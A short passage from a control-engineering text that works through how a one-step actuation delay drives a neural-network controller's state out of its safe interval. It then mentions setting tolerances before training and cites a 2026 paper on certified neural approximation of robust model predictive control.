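Delay can use up the margin much faster. Suppose the control arrives one step late, so that x⁺ = 2x + π(x_prev), where x_prev is the previous state. If both states are 1, the next state is −0.2, but the one after that is 2(−0.2) − 2.2 = −2.6, far outside the interval. Treated as an estimation error, the delay is an error of 1.2 at the second step, more than three times what the loop tolerates. The check should instead include the previous state as part of x.

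Designers can also set the tolerance before training the network, as in the earlier comparisons with a robust MPC controller. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) does this too, and its guarantee becomes probabilistic when the disturbances are random.
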